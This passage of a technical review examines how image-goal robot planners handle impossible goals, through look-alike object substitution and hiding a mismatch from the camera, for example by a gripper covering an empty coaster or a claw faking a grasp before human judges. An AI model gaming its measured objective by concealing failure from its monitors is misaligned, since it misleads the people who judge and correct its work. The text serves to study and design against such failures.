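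Results from two newer benchmarks fit this explanation. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), models often succeeded even when much of an object was hidden, but their performance dropped sharply when the familiar layout changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) still found large weaknesses in models that scored well on standard tests.

An experiment could test whether a robot is going to a memorized location or minimizing distance to the goal image by placing the look-alike away from the missing object's usual spot. Suppose the red mug is gone, a stapler is in its place, and a blue mug is at the other end of the table. A robot that goes to a memorized location will pick up the stapler, while one that minimizes distance to a photograph of the red mug on its coaster will tend to take the blue mug, if the substitution lowers the total distance.

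### Robots that receive a picture

No one seems to have published a test in which an image-goal agent is given a picture of an absent object and its behavior is recorded, although some experiments come close.

In *Grasp2Vec*, Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018) showed a robot a picture of an object to take from a bin. They trained an image encoder so that the embedding of the bin before a grasp, minus its embedding afterwards, would equal the embedding of the object removed. During grasping practice, the reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the pictured object and the one the robot picked up.

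In simulation, the robot grasped the right object in 80.1% of trials with familiar objects and 53.9% with new ones. A robot that ignored the picture when grasping scored 18.3% and 21.9%. A robot whose reward came from an ordinary autoencoder did no better, at 18.7% and 20.9%, so comparing embeddings helps only if the encoder distinguishes the objects. Even the better encoder sometimes located the wrong object, such as the wrong one of two mugs, or an object of the right colour with a similar but incorrect shape.

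The pictures used as goals in training showed objects the robot had just taken from the same bin, so the tests did not include a missing object. But the reward suggests that if a pictured mug were missing, the robot would learn to grasp the object whose embedding was most similar to the mug's. The reward for grasping an object is its similarity to the pictured one, which can't fall below zero because the embeddings contain no negative numbers. Picking up nothing earns zero, so grasping any object would be at least as good. On the real robot, Jang and colleagues added a safeguard that dropped any object whose similarity to the picture was below 0.7 and searched again. Nobody has reported how well that works when the right object is missing.

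*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) includes a case where a robot trained on impossible goals. The simulated robot practised pushing a puck, randomly coloured in each episode, toward goals it generated for itself. Its reward rose as the latent distance to the goal fell. An older method often generated goals with a puck of another colour, such as a red one when only a blue one was present, and the robot trained this way never improved on its initial random behaviour. When Nair and colleagues made the generated goals keep the colours of the current scene, performance approached that of a robot given the exact positions.

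Pushing the blue puck to where the goal showed a red one would have been object substitution and good practice for the real task. The first robot apparently did not learn to do this reliably. That may be because its goals were impossible, but the better method also changed the encoder so that colour interfered less with position, which could also explain the difference. The final tests used feasible goals, and Nair and colleagues did not count substitutions during training, so the experiment can't show how often the robot tried one.

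Other work with image goals rules out absent objects by design. In *Actionable Models* (2021), real robots learned to grasp and rearrange objects when given a picture of the goal. The researchers made each picture by first arranging the objects in the same scene and photographing them, which guaranteed that every goal was possible.

*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) also used feasible goals, but found signs that a robot can act on the wrong part of a goal image. With three objects on the table, a policy given a goal image succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 70% for one given a simpler visual prompt. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that accidental shifts of other objects in the goal image diverted the first policy from its main task. This would be the same kind of error as moving the chopping board back while the coaster stays empty.

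### What carries over to latent planners

Luo and colleagues' formula requires only a set of possible outcomes and a score for each, so it can also describe a latent planner if the reward is the negative of the latent distance. But the planner selects much more aggressively than their training did, because each round of its search keeps only the few best candidates. A wrong-object outcome therefore has to score among the very best, not just above average, to be kept.

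When the goal is feasible, the correct outcome has a large advantage in a latent planner because its real distance from the goal is close to zero. Robometer scored successes only slightly higher on average than wrong-drawer outcomes (.64 against .61). The rise in wrong-object failures on the drawer task is therefore poor evidence that a latent planner would choose the wrong object when the right one is within reach.

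The comparison is more informative when success is impossible. If the middle drawer had been locked and Robometer's scores for the remaining attempts had stayed the same, wrong-object failures would have made up 17% of attempts before training. The weights in the earlier table would raise that share to 33%, and a stronger search would raise it further, because the wrong drawer would have the highest mean reward by a wide margin.

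A photograph might not cause the same mistake with the drawer, because it shows which drawer should be open. Opening the upper drawer would add a second mismatch without fixing the one at the middle drawer. The stacking task is closer to the goal-image case. If the goal image shows a red cube on the block and only the near-red one is available, stacking the near-red cube reproduces most of the picture. Robometer's high scores for that cube show that a visual model can give too little weight to a small difference in colour, but Robometer judges videos against instructions, so its scores are weak evidence about distances in DINOv2 or LeWorldModel.

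The re-rendering repair would work on the earlier mug example if the planner knew that only the red mug mattered. Re-rendering the scene with the blue mug back by the kettle would raise the measured distance for the substitution from 5 to 9, the same as for doing nothing. A written instruction names the object that matters, but with a goal image somebody would have to supply that information separately.

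Memorized locations may be less of a problem for latent planners, which search for actions that suit the current scene instead of repeating demonstrated ones. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave goals as sentences to a planner based on LeWorldModel. In a navigation task, it succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 100% when given a goal image. When they swapped the named zone with a decoy, the planner went to the named zone's new location. However, the zone was always present, and reaching it did not involve picking anything up.

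A latent planner's world model could still memorize an object's location. If a mug stood in the same spot in every training recording, the model might predict that closing the gripper there lifts a mug, even when the spot is empty. The planner would then send the arm to grasp at the empty spot. This would look the same as the behaviour in the salad dressing test, but the cause would be a false prediction about the mug.

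## Hiding the mismatch from the camera

A latent planner compares pictures, so a robot can also lower the distance by changing how much of the scene the camera sees. If the goal image shows a mug on a coaster and the coaster is empty, the robot can put something between the coaster and the camera. No object replaces the mug, but the picture no longer shows the empty coaster. No published experiment seems to have counted how often a latent planner does this. The evidence below comes from robots given feasible tasks, including one whose performance people judged by eye.

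### An arm in front of the coaster

Suppose the red mug is missing, and the goal image shows it on the coaster with the robot's arm out of the frame. As in the earlier example, each mismatched patch adds 1, the mug covers 4 patches, and substituting a blue mug from outside the frame leaves a mismatch of 1. An arm held in front of the coaster covers 40 patches, including the mug's 4. The table compares the total mismatch over all patches with the total that leaves out patches showing the robot.

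| Final scene | Every patch counts | Robot patches ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the coaster, arm out of the frame (not possible) | 0 | 0 |
| Coaster empty, arm out of the frame | 4 | 4 |
| Blue mug on the coaster, arm out of the frame | 1 | 1 |
| Coaster empty, arm in front of it | 40 | 0 |

With the first cost, covering the coaster is a bad move because the arm adds a mismatch in all 40 patches. The arm's dominance, which causes trouble in ordinary tasks, is a protection here. Covering would pay only if the arm looked more like the goal than whatever it hid. With the pixel colours used earlier, the bare coaster differs from the red mug by 10,500 at each pixel. A mid-grey gripper, at (120, 120, 120), differs by

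(200 − 120)² + (30 − 120)² + (30 − 120)² = 22,600

so hiding the coaster behind it makes the match worse. A gripper with red fingers might improve it.

With the second cost, the arm removes the mismatch without adding any. The total falls to zero, which is lower than for the blue mug and the same as for the outcome the person wanted.

Covering may also be easier to find than substitution, which can raise the distance before lowering it. As an arm slides across the coaster, it hides one patch after another, and the second cost falls from 4 to 0 without rising. The movement also avoids contact, which the learned world model in Sakib and colleagues' experiments predicted badly.

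Averaging over the visible patches gives only partial protection. On a grid of 196 patches, covering the coaster with the arm leaves 156 visible. If M other mismatched patches stay in view, this changes the average from (M + 4)/196 to M/156, which lowers it whenever M is below 15.6. If the rest of the scene matches the photograph, M is zero and covering the coaster is still the best move.

### The robot-aware cost

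There are good reasons to ignore robot pixels. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, wanted a planner trained on one robot to work on another, with goal images that didn't need to show a robot at all. Their planner predicts future images instead of embeddings. It knows the arm's shape and joint angles, so it can work out which pixels the arm will occupy in each predicted image. The cost is

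C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖

Here r̂ is the predicted position of the robot's hand and r_g is its goal position. The second term compares the predicted image, ô_w, with the goal image, o_w,g, outside the robot's pixels. λ sets the weight of the hand's position in the cost. For pushing tasks, Hu and colleagues set λ to zero, so the robot had no direct effect on the cost.

The first test of the robot-aware cost used the simulator's exact predictions. The robot had to push an object 10 cm to the place shown in a goal image that contained no robot. It succeeded in 95% of 100 tasks with the robot-aware cost and 16% with an ordinary pixel cost. The pixel cost led the planner to move the arm out of the picture instead of moving the object. On a real Franka arm, using a model trained only on a different robot, the robot-aware planner completed 22 of 30 pushes. Planners with the pixel cost completed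 none.

Hu and colleagues also filmed a person pushing objects and used the last frame of each of five videos as a goal image, with the person's arm still in view. They marked the arm by hand so that the cost function would exclude it. The robot-aware planner achieved all five goals, but none when it used the pixel cost instead. All five images were strictly infeasible because no robot pose could reproduce a human arm. But the object could still reach its place, and ignoring the arm let the planner do this useful part of the task.

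The paper acknowledges that, because this cost skips the robot's pixels, a gripper that hides the object could be a local minimum, meaning an outcome that scores better than anything close to it but not best overall. It reports that this was not a problem in practice, because the search was powerful enough to find the true solution, which has a lower cost.

That reply makes sense for a pushing task. An object in the wrong place usually causes two mismatches, one where it is and one where it should be. If each covers 4 patches, 8 patches mismatch in total. A gripper in front of the object hides only 4 of them, while pushing the object into place removes all 8.

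When the red mug is missing, the only mismatch is at the coaster, and the gripper can hide all of it. Covering the coaster therefore brings the planner's objective to zero, the global minimum, and a more powerful search is more likely to find this solution. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested a robot-aware planner with a missing object.

One possible fix is to add a small penalty, c, for every patch the arm hides. Covering the coaster would then carry a penalty of 40c, which is worse than leaving it in view if c exceeds 0.1. But the penalty would bring back some of the arm's influence, which the robot-aware cost was meant to remove. Another option is to compare the scene with the goal image only after the arm has moved out of view.

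### Objects as screens, and the camera itself

An object used as a screen still counts toward the robot-aware cost, because the mask removes only the robot. A cereal box in front of the coaster would add a mismatch wherever it was visible, and perhaps another in the place it was moved from. A screen helps only if it looks like the missing mug from the camera's position. An object's height in a picture is roughly proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so a red eggcup 5 cm tall at 50 cm looks as tall as a 10 cm mug at one metre. The eggcup could therefore replace the mug in the picture without being near the coaster.

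Hiding works much better with an object that shouldn't be there. Suppose the goal image shows a tidy table with a cereal box on it. The table now also has a dirty cup, and the robot can't reach the sink. If it pushes the cup behind the box, the camera's picture matches the goal image. The distance is close to zero with either cost function, and a better encoder can't help because the two pictures are practically the same. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that minimizes visible clutter by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

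Moving or blocking the camera, by contrast, would usually increase the measured difference from the goal image, because most of the picture changes at once. A planner is also unlikely to predict any benefit from knocking the camera if the camera stood still in all its training recordings. But if the software drops unusable pixels from the comparison, a blocked lens would add nothing to the measured difference, for the same reason that a masked arm adds nothing.

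In *DUET-DINO*, Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026) shifted a side camera by up to 20 cm and turned it by up to 11.5 degrees while simulated robots reached for a banana. Two planners that used only that camera failed in all 30 runs. Even with the camera in place, their success rates across ten reaching tasks were only 18% and 20%. Because the researchers moved the camera themselves, the result shows that these planners were fragile but gives no evidence that a planner would move a camera to lower its cost.

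In *EgoReveal* (2026), a robot moves its camera sideways to get a clear view of a partly hidden object before picking it up. The viewing stage counts as successful only if the object is completely unobstructed when the robot switches to grasping, so a robot can't pass this kind of test by hiding the object.

### The claw that seemed to grasp

The best-known example of a robot hiding a failure comes from an experiment with human judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), describe the training method:

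1. The agent tries the task, and the software selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip in each pair, or marks them as equally good.
3. A neural network learns a reward that predicts these choices.
4. The agent trains to increase that reward, while people continue to compare new clips.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help human judges estimate depth. According to OpenAI, this addressed the problem, but the post doesn't give success rates before or after the change.

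Dharna and colleagues attribute the illusion to the single viewpoint. From one side, a claw around an object and a claw in front of it can look alike. Judges who can't tell them apart should rate them about equally, so the learned reward will be similar for both. The agent has little reason to learn the finger control that a real grasp requires if an easier movement earns a similar reward.

This case helps test Hu and colleagues' reply because a real grasp was possible. Their argument depends on the true solution having a lower cost and on the search finding it. With the claw, the true solution may have looked no better to the judges and was probably harder to learn.

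The experiment is only indirect evidence about latent planners, because a person rather than an embedding judged the result and the task had no goal image. It shows that one camera view can hide a failed grasp from people. An encoder might detect a difference that people missed in a two-second clip, or give it almost no weight. The white lines could also help an encoder, but nobody appears to have tested that.

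### Adding a second camera

Hu and colleagues suggest adding a second viewpoint to deal with occlusion by the gripper. In simulated pick-and-place trials, it raised the robot-aware planner's success from 8 of 20 to 14 of 20. They didn't count how often the gripper hid the object in either condition. A second view also provides depth information, which is useful in any grasping task, and with only 20 trials per condition some of the gain could be chance.

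The earlier calculation shows what effect a second camera would have when the mug is missing. Suppose each camera has its own goal image, robot pixels are excluded from both views, and the planner adds the two cameras' costs.

| Final scene | First camera | Second camera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaster empty, arm out of both views | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coaster empty, arm hides it from the first camera | 0 | 4 | 4 |
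| Blue mug on the coaster, arm out of both views | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coaster empty, arm hides it from both cameras | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a second camera, the planner still has an incentive to hide the coaster, because hiding it from one camera halves the cost. But substituting the blue mug lowers the cost further, so that becomes the planner's best option. If the robot can hide the coaster from both cameras at once, perhaps by lowering a large gripper over it, the total cost is zero again. The cameras should be far enough apart that no single pose of the arm blocks both.

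The arm rarely blocks a wrist camera's view of the object in front of the hand. Nilavadi and colleagues gave their latent planner a side camera and a wrist camera, with a goal image for each. With DINOv3 as the encoder, the success rate over 100 simulated reaching runs was 18% using the side camera alone, 79% using the wrist camera alone and 92% using both.

Most of the benefit of combining the two camera views seems to have come from training on them together. When Nilavadi and colleagues combined separately trained models for the two cameras, success was 78%, no better than with the wrist camera alone. The wrist camera can also miss objects, such as a coffee pot near a corner of the table that was out of its view at the start. All these tasks were feasible, and the planner's cost function included the robot's pixels, so hiding a mismatch behind the robot would itself have added to the cost.

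### Remembering what is behind the arm

A robot that has already seen the empty coaster could remember it. If the planner compared the goal with the remembered scene instead of the latest picture, putting the arm in front of the coaster would leave the cost at 4.

*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) gives a memory of this kind to robots that learn by trial and error in simulation. It removes the fixed background and the robot from each image, leaving only the movable objects. The reward is the negative squared distance between the embedding of this object-only image and that of the goal. If the arm hides an object, the image may be empty.

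ROLL treats a missing mug differently from Hu and colleagues' robot-aware cost, which drops the region covered by the arm from the comparison, including the mug in the goal image. In ROLL the mug stays in the goal, and the robot's own object-only image has no mug whether or not the arm covers the coaster, so covering it should gain nothing. Memory matters when the arm covers an object in the wrong place, because that does remove the object from the image.

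Wang and colleagues provide that memory with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries information from one frame to the next. They take a recording of T frames, erase part of the object in frame t, and train the network to minimize

L = 1/(T − t + 1) × Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖², for i from t to T

where zᵢ is the embedding of frame i in the original recording and zᵢ* is its embedding in the altered one. The network can do this well only by using earlier frames to work out where the object is.

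To test it, they erased 85% of the pixels in the object-only image of a puck and looked for the uncovered frame with the nearest embedding. The puck's position in that frame was off by about 1 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm without the extra training and 3.1 cm without the memory network. In a task where the arm often blocked the view of the puck, the robot learned very poorly without the memory network.

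The method assumes that objects move smoothly and that the arm hides them for only a few frames. An arm that stays in front of an object until the end of the attempt breaks the second assumption. If the memory fades, hiding the object may become advantageous.

In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) also measured how much memory helps. Their robot pushes clutter aside to free a target object while its own arm blocks the camera. For each object, the controller receives a visibility flag and the number of steps since the camera last saw it. In the simulated tests, the researchers also gave each otherwise visible object a 10% chance of being hidden from the controller at every decision. The controller succeeded in 90.7% of 511 scenes, compared with 85.8% without its memory network.

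On a real arm, the method succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and took 67 seconds on average. A controller that needed to see the whole scene succeeded in 95%, but it pulled the arm back about 17 times per trial and took 193 seconds. Boyalakuntla and colleagues still withdrew the arm once at the end to check whether the gripper could now grasp the target. A final check like this would stop a robot from blocking the camera's view with its own arm when success is judged. However, their robot started with a clear view of everything and had no goal image to match.

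Guessing what is hidden is riskier than remembering it. In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) put a magenta patch over the block in the starting image of Push-T. The patch cut DINO-WM's success from 67% to 28% with a DINOv2 encoder and from 80% to 33% with their own. Their encoder comes with a network trained to predict hidden patches, and using that network to fill in the covered area raised success to 59%.

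They warn that such a network may produce plausible but incorrect content when the visible part of the scene doesn't determine what is hidden. That could make things worse when the mug is missing, because a network that has learned that coasters usually have mugs on them might fill in a mug behind the arm. The covered coaster would then match the goal image.

Some learned rewards deal more directly with objects being hidden from the camera. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) adds a hand, box or cloth in front of the work area in some training images without changing the progress score. This should train the model not to score hiding an object as progress, although it still needs earlier frames to infer what is behind a complete cover. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) estimates the confidence of its reward predictions, so a planner could treat a high score with low confidence as suspect.

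Memory could also help with the cup behind the cereal box, because the robot saw the cup go there. A camera on the far side of the table would also show the cup, but the planner would need a second goal photograph, taken from that side while the table was tidy.

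## Which kinds of goal invite look-alikes

A goal photograph records everything in the camera's view, including things the person never cared about. Other kinds of goal specify less, which changes when a goal becomes infeasible and what can pass for a missing object.

Suppose a person wants a robot to put a particular red mug, which has a chipped handle, on a shelf, but the mug is in the locked dishwasher. The robot can reach an unchipped red mug of the same model, a blue mug of the same shape, and a red bowl. Nobody seems to have tested the goals below side by side, so the last column is inferred from how a planner would calculate each cost.

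| Goal | What the planner compares | What stays free | When the goal is infeasible | Likely look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole goal image | Everything in view | Only what the camera can't see | Something in view has changed for good | The unchipped mug, or an empty shelf with the rest of the scene in place |
| Masked object | The patches where the mug should be | The rest of the scene | The mug is missing or its place is blocked | The unchipped mug, then perhaps the blue one |
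| Marked point | A chosen point's position in the picture | Orientation and the other objects | The object disappears or can't reach the spot | A red object that the tracker takes for the mug |
| Object pose | Coordinates, sometimes angles | Colour and markings | The same as for a marked point | Whatever the detector labels as the mug |
| Object slot | One embedding for the mug | The other objects | No object matches the embedding | The object with the nearest embedding |
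| Success images with a classifier | The estimated probability of success | Whatever varies among the images | No reachable scene is a success | A scene unlike any failure in training |
| Text embedding | The scene and a description | Whatever the words leave out | Nothing fits the description | Any red mug |
| Generated image or embedding | The scene and a model's guess | Only what the guess leaves out | The model invents an object or pose | The real object nearest to the invented one |

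### Whole images and masked objects

A mask limits the comparison to the patches where the goal image shows the mug. The arm and the chopping board then no longer distract the planner, but the mask also discards evidence of a substitution. In one version of the earlier coaster example, the gap by the kettle added 7 to the distance, so using the blue mug cost 10 and doing nothing cost 9. If the same numbers apply to the shelf, the mask leaves out the gap, and using the blue mug costs only 3. The earlier condition for substitution, I + D < A, becomes

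I < A

Masking may also make the substitution easier to find. When the robot lifts the blue mug, the whole-image distance rises from 9 to 16, even before counting the arm, while the masked distance stays at 9 until something reaches the shelf.

A mask can sometimes prevent a substitution instead. Suppose the encoder assigns a cost of 9 to an empty shelf and 10 to a shelf holding the wrong mug, a blue one. The blue mug starts on a worktop that is bare in the goal image, which adds 2. When the cost covers the whole image, moving the blue mug to the shelf lowers it from 11 to 10. When a mask leaves out the worktop, the same move raises the cost from 9 to 10.

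A cropped picture of only the mug also doesn't specify the mug's position. Jang and colleagues gave their grasping robot goals like this. For the shelf task, a robot with only this picture would need to get the destination from another source.

### Marked points

The planner in visual foresight, described earlier, could pursue a marked point instead of a whole image. Its cost added up the point's expected distance from its destination over the predicted frames:

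c = Σₜ E‖d̂ₜ − d_g‖

Here d̂ₜ is the point's predicted position at step t and d_g is its destination. Because the person marks the object in the robot's current camera view, they would notice a missing mug before the robot moved. If the destination is out of reach, the cost still falls as the mug gets closer, so the robot moves the right mug near the destination instead of using a look-alike.

But the software has to keep track of the marked point. Ebert and colleagues used a registration network, which compares two pictures and estimates where each pixel has moved. It matched the current picture to the starting picture and, if the person supplied one, to a goal image. In 20 pushes of 30 cm, the planner succeeded 66% of the time with registration, 45% with a standard tracker and 20% when it relied on its own predictions. In 15 cm pushes, all three versions succeeded 83% of the time.

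Registration to a distant goal image could fail. In one example, the network matched the current picture to the starting picture but not to the goal image, because the object was too far from its destination. As the object moves, matching the starting picture usually gets harder and matching the goal image gets easier. Ebert and colleagues therefore gave each match a weight based on colour:

λᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ)

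where eᵢ is the colour difference between the marked pixel and the pixel the network found. If the differences are 10 for the starting picture and 40 for the goal image, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

Ebert and colleagues warned that a good colour match can still point to the wrong object if several have the same colour. If somebody takes the red mug away after the person has marked it, the network might find the red bowl instead, give that match a high weight, and send the bowl to the shelf. The weights also add up to 1, so if both matches are terrible, with differences of 200 each, both get a weight of 0.5, as they would if both were excellent. The formula therefore discards the large errors that could have shown that the mug was gone.

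A marked point in one camera view doesn't specify depth either. A mug held in front of the shelf, along the camera's line of sight, can appear exactly at the marked point. Ebert and colleagues used two cameras for tasks that required a position in three dimensions.

### Coordinates and object slots

A person can also give the desired position as coordinates. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, replaced the camera in four simulated tasks with a simulated laser scanner. The scanner produces a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions where its rays hit something. Their encoders received only these coordinates, without colour. For the cube task, the goal was the cube's intended position.

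Such an encoder represents a red mug and a blue mug of the same shape identically, so the identity cost is zero. It would represent the red bowl differently because of its shape. The cube task had only one cube, so the experiment doesn't show how the planner would choose between similar objects.

With an ordinary camera, a detector usually has to find the mug before a planner can use the mug's coordinates. If the detector labels the blue mug as the red one, the planner can reach a cost of zero by putting the blue mug in the right position, and the mistake would not show in the coordinates.

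A goal given as coordinates can also leave out the result that matters. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to train a robot to drape a cloth over a box using a reward based only on the distance between its hand and the hand's goal position (*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*). The robot learned to move its hand straight to that position without draping the cloth.

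Object slots keep some information about appearance. A slot encoder divides an image into a fixed number of embeddings, ideally one for each object. To pursue a goal for the mug alone, a planner could compare the mug's goal embedding g with the nearest embedding in the predicted scene:

C = minᵢ ‖sᵢ − g‖²

where sᵢ is the embedding of object i. The formula always finds a match, even if the mug is missing. Suppose the blue mug is the nearest match, and its distance is the sum of an identity cost I and a position cost P. Leaving it by the kettle costs I + P, while putting it on the shelf costs only I. Substitution therefore lowers the distance however large I is, as long as no other object becomes a better match. A planner could avoid this if the formula allowed "no match" at a fixed cost. The empty shelf would then have an absence cost again, and the identity cost would affect the decision.

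### Success images and a classifier

Some goals have no single correct picture. Singh and colleagues had a robot arm insert a book into a shelf with several empty slots. They used 80 images of successful placements in different slots to train a classifier that estimated the probability that a picture showed a success. A single goal image would have required the same slot every time, but with the classifier the robot usually learned to choose the nearest one. If another book fills one slot, the robot can no longer match a photograph of success in that slot, but it can still shelve the book in another.

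Varying a feature across the success images trains the classifier to ignore it. Ebert and colleagues trained a classifier to learn each new arrangement from five success images in which the arm was in random positions. On 20 arrangements of unfamiliar objects, a planner using this classifier did substantially better on average than planners using pixel or embedding distance.

A classifier also needs failures, and a robot that learns by trial and error may find failures that the training images didn't cover. The classifier can mistake these for successes and reward the robot for repeating them. Singh and colleagues countered this by asking a person about selected outcomes:

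1. Train the classifier on the initial images.
2. Let the robot practise, with the logarithm of the estimated success probability as its reward.
3. At fixed intervals, find the scene since the last question that the classifier rates most likely to be a success.
4. Ask a person whether it is one, add the answer to the training data, and update the classifier.

The scene the classifier rated highest was chosen for the question because only a highly rated scene can be a false success. Asking about the scenes the classifier was least sure of worked less well.

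Their full method also used the robot's own experience as examples of failure, a technique introduced by an earlier method called VICE. The table gives success rates over ten trials with a real robot arm.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Own experience only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
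| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The questions column applies to the two methods that used them. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours.

These results don't show that a classifier would learn which mug to use. Suppose every success image shows the chipped mug on the shelf, and every failure image shows the same mug somewhere else. No training image shows a different mug on the shelf, so training does little to teach the classifier to recognise the chip or even the colour.

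Asking the person questions could help if the robot practised while the right mug was missing. The blue mug on the shelf would probably get one of the highest ratings, so the program would show it to the person, who could reject it. The program might then ask about the unchipped red mug. A planner that uses a finished classifier cannot ask the person such questions.

The way the program turns probabilities into rewards also matters. Suppose the classifier gives the blue mug on the shelf a 2% chance of being a success and the empty shelf a 0.01% chance. Both are almost certainly failures, but if the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the mug scores about −3.9 and the empty shelf about −9.2, so the reward strongly favours the mug. Ebert and colleagues set the reward to zero for any probability below a threshold. Under that rule both outcomes would score zero, so the reward would not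 favour the substitute.

### Text goals and selecting one object

A text goal such as "the red mug on the shelf" doesn't mention the chip, so the unchipped mug satisfies it and the goal is still feasible. If a person wants their own chipped mug, bringing the unchipped one is object substitution, and matching the text more closely can't prevent it. A longer description might help if the encoder responds to the added detail. Another problem is that some of the language-instructed robots in the earlier experiments largely ignored which object the instruction named.

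Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, argue that text may be too coarse for details such as an exact position. Their planner, ConfigWM, uses a goal image for those details and a short text query to select the relevant object. They built it as follows:

1. Copy the main object from other recordings, such as the T-shaped block in Push-T, and paste up to eight moving copies into each image. Every copy has a different colour.
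2. Train an encoder that receives the crowded image and a query such as "red T block". Its output must match DINOv2's embedding of the same scene with only the red block left in.
3. Encode the current image and the goal image with the same query, then plan with the usual squared distance.

The cube task used whole scenes tiled together, with differently coloured robot arms, and the query named an arm. The table compares ConfigWM with LeWM and with a version that uses an ordinary DINOv2 encoder and no query. Each pair of numbers gives the success rates with no look-alikes and with eight. The world models were trained with the same number of look-alikes as in the test.

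| Task | LeWM | DINOv2, no query | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100% → 41% | 98% → 53% | 97% → 94% |
| Push-T | 81% → 6% | 59% → 4% | 49% → 36% |
| Cube | 81% → 53% | 81% → 53% | 83% → 68% |

On Cube with eight look-alikes, the two planners without a query did no better than random actions, which succeed 53% of the time. Only ConfigWM had the advantage of an encoder trained on matched pairs of crowded and clean images.

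Shen and colleagues also replaced the correct query with one naming another object in the scene. The average success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions, so the query strongly affected what the planner pursued.

The experiment doesn't test substitution, because the look-alikes existed only in the images and the robot couldn't move them. Each look-alike also had its own colour, and the queried object was always present. If the encoder works as intended, the query "red mug" should remove the blue mug from the embedding. Moving the blue mug to the shelf would then not change the distance, so the robot would have no incentive to use it, but the unchipped red mug would still match. Nobody has reported what the encoder does when nothing in the scene fits the query.

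On Push-T without look-alikes, ConfigWM succeeded 32 percentage points less often than LeWM. Much of that gap probably comes from the DINOv2 encoder, since the version without a query was already 23 points behind. Adding the query, which selects one object, accounts for the remaining 9 points or so.

Shen and colleagues also trained larger versions of the encoder on real images to which an image-editing model had added irrelevant objects. The editing instructions forbade adding a look-alike or substitute for anything in the task. This may teach the encoder to ignore a vase next to a target mug, but it doesn't train it to tell one mug from another.

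### Goals that a model generates

A robot can also generate its own goal images from an instruction. SuSIE (2023) edits the current camera image to show how the scene should look about 20 steps later, and a separate policy trained on demonstrations then moves the robot toward that image. A latent planner could use the generated image as a goal, though SuSIE itself isn't a latent planner.

A model that generates goal images can draw a scene that the robot can't produce. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) shows generated goals with invented objects, including a blue bowl-like shape. In a simulated environment new to the model, it often drew the objects with the wrong shapes and colours. A generated goal can therefore be unreachable even when the instruction is feasible and the right object is in view.

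GHIL-Glue makes two changes to systems like SuSIE. It generates four to eight candidate images. A classifier estimates how likely each one is to represent progress on the instruction, and the robot pursues the image with the highest score. GHIL-Glue creates the classifier's training examples of failure by taking a real change in the scene and substituting the wrong instruction, substituting the wrong later image, or reversing the order of the earlier and later images.

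The other change makes the policy and the classifier more tolerant of flaws in generated images. During training, Hatch and colleagues cropped the current and goal images differently and varied their brightness, contrast and colour separately.

On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row, SuSIE completed 2.94 tasks on average. Filtering alone raised this to 2.96, separate image changes alone to 3.51, and both together to 3.69. UniPi, which generates a video instead of a single image, benefited more from filtering. Its average rose from 1.02 to 1.36 with filtering alone and to 1.56 with both changes. On a real robot arm, using both changes raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 of 120 trials.

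The filter checks for progress but doesn't check whether the robot can reach the pictured scene. Hatch and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a separate network to estimate whether the policy can reach each image. If the red mug is in the dishwasher, a generated picture of it on the shelf would look like excellent progress on "put the red mug on the shelf". The filter might rank this picture above a feasible one. It also always picks a candidate, even when all the scores are low.

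In one trial, the instruction was to put a banana in a drawer, but the classifier gave its highest score to an image of the banana going into a bowl, and the robot followed that image. The next set of generated images all showed the drawer, so Hatch and colleagues count this as a near miss. They suggest that the training data may have contained many examples of objects going into bowls.

The tolerance that helps with flawed pictures could also make substitution more likely. If the colour setting works as in standard image software, the hues of the two images could differ by up to a fifth of the colour circle, which is more than the difference between red and yellow. A policy trained this way may treat a yellow mug as a badly drawn red one. But training shifted the colours of the whole image together, so the policy could still learn to notice when only the mug is the wrong colour. Hatch and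 colleagues did not test this.

### Averages of possible goals

A model can skip the picture and generate a goal embedding directly. Oberweger and colleagues trained a network to turn a target position into a goal embedding, so that nobody had to supply a scan of the finished scene. A position leaves much of the scene open, such as the pose of the arm. A network trained to minimize squared error then predicts the average embedding of all the recorded scenes that fit:

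m(c) = E[z | c]

where c is the target position and z is the embedding of a scene with the object there.

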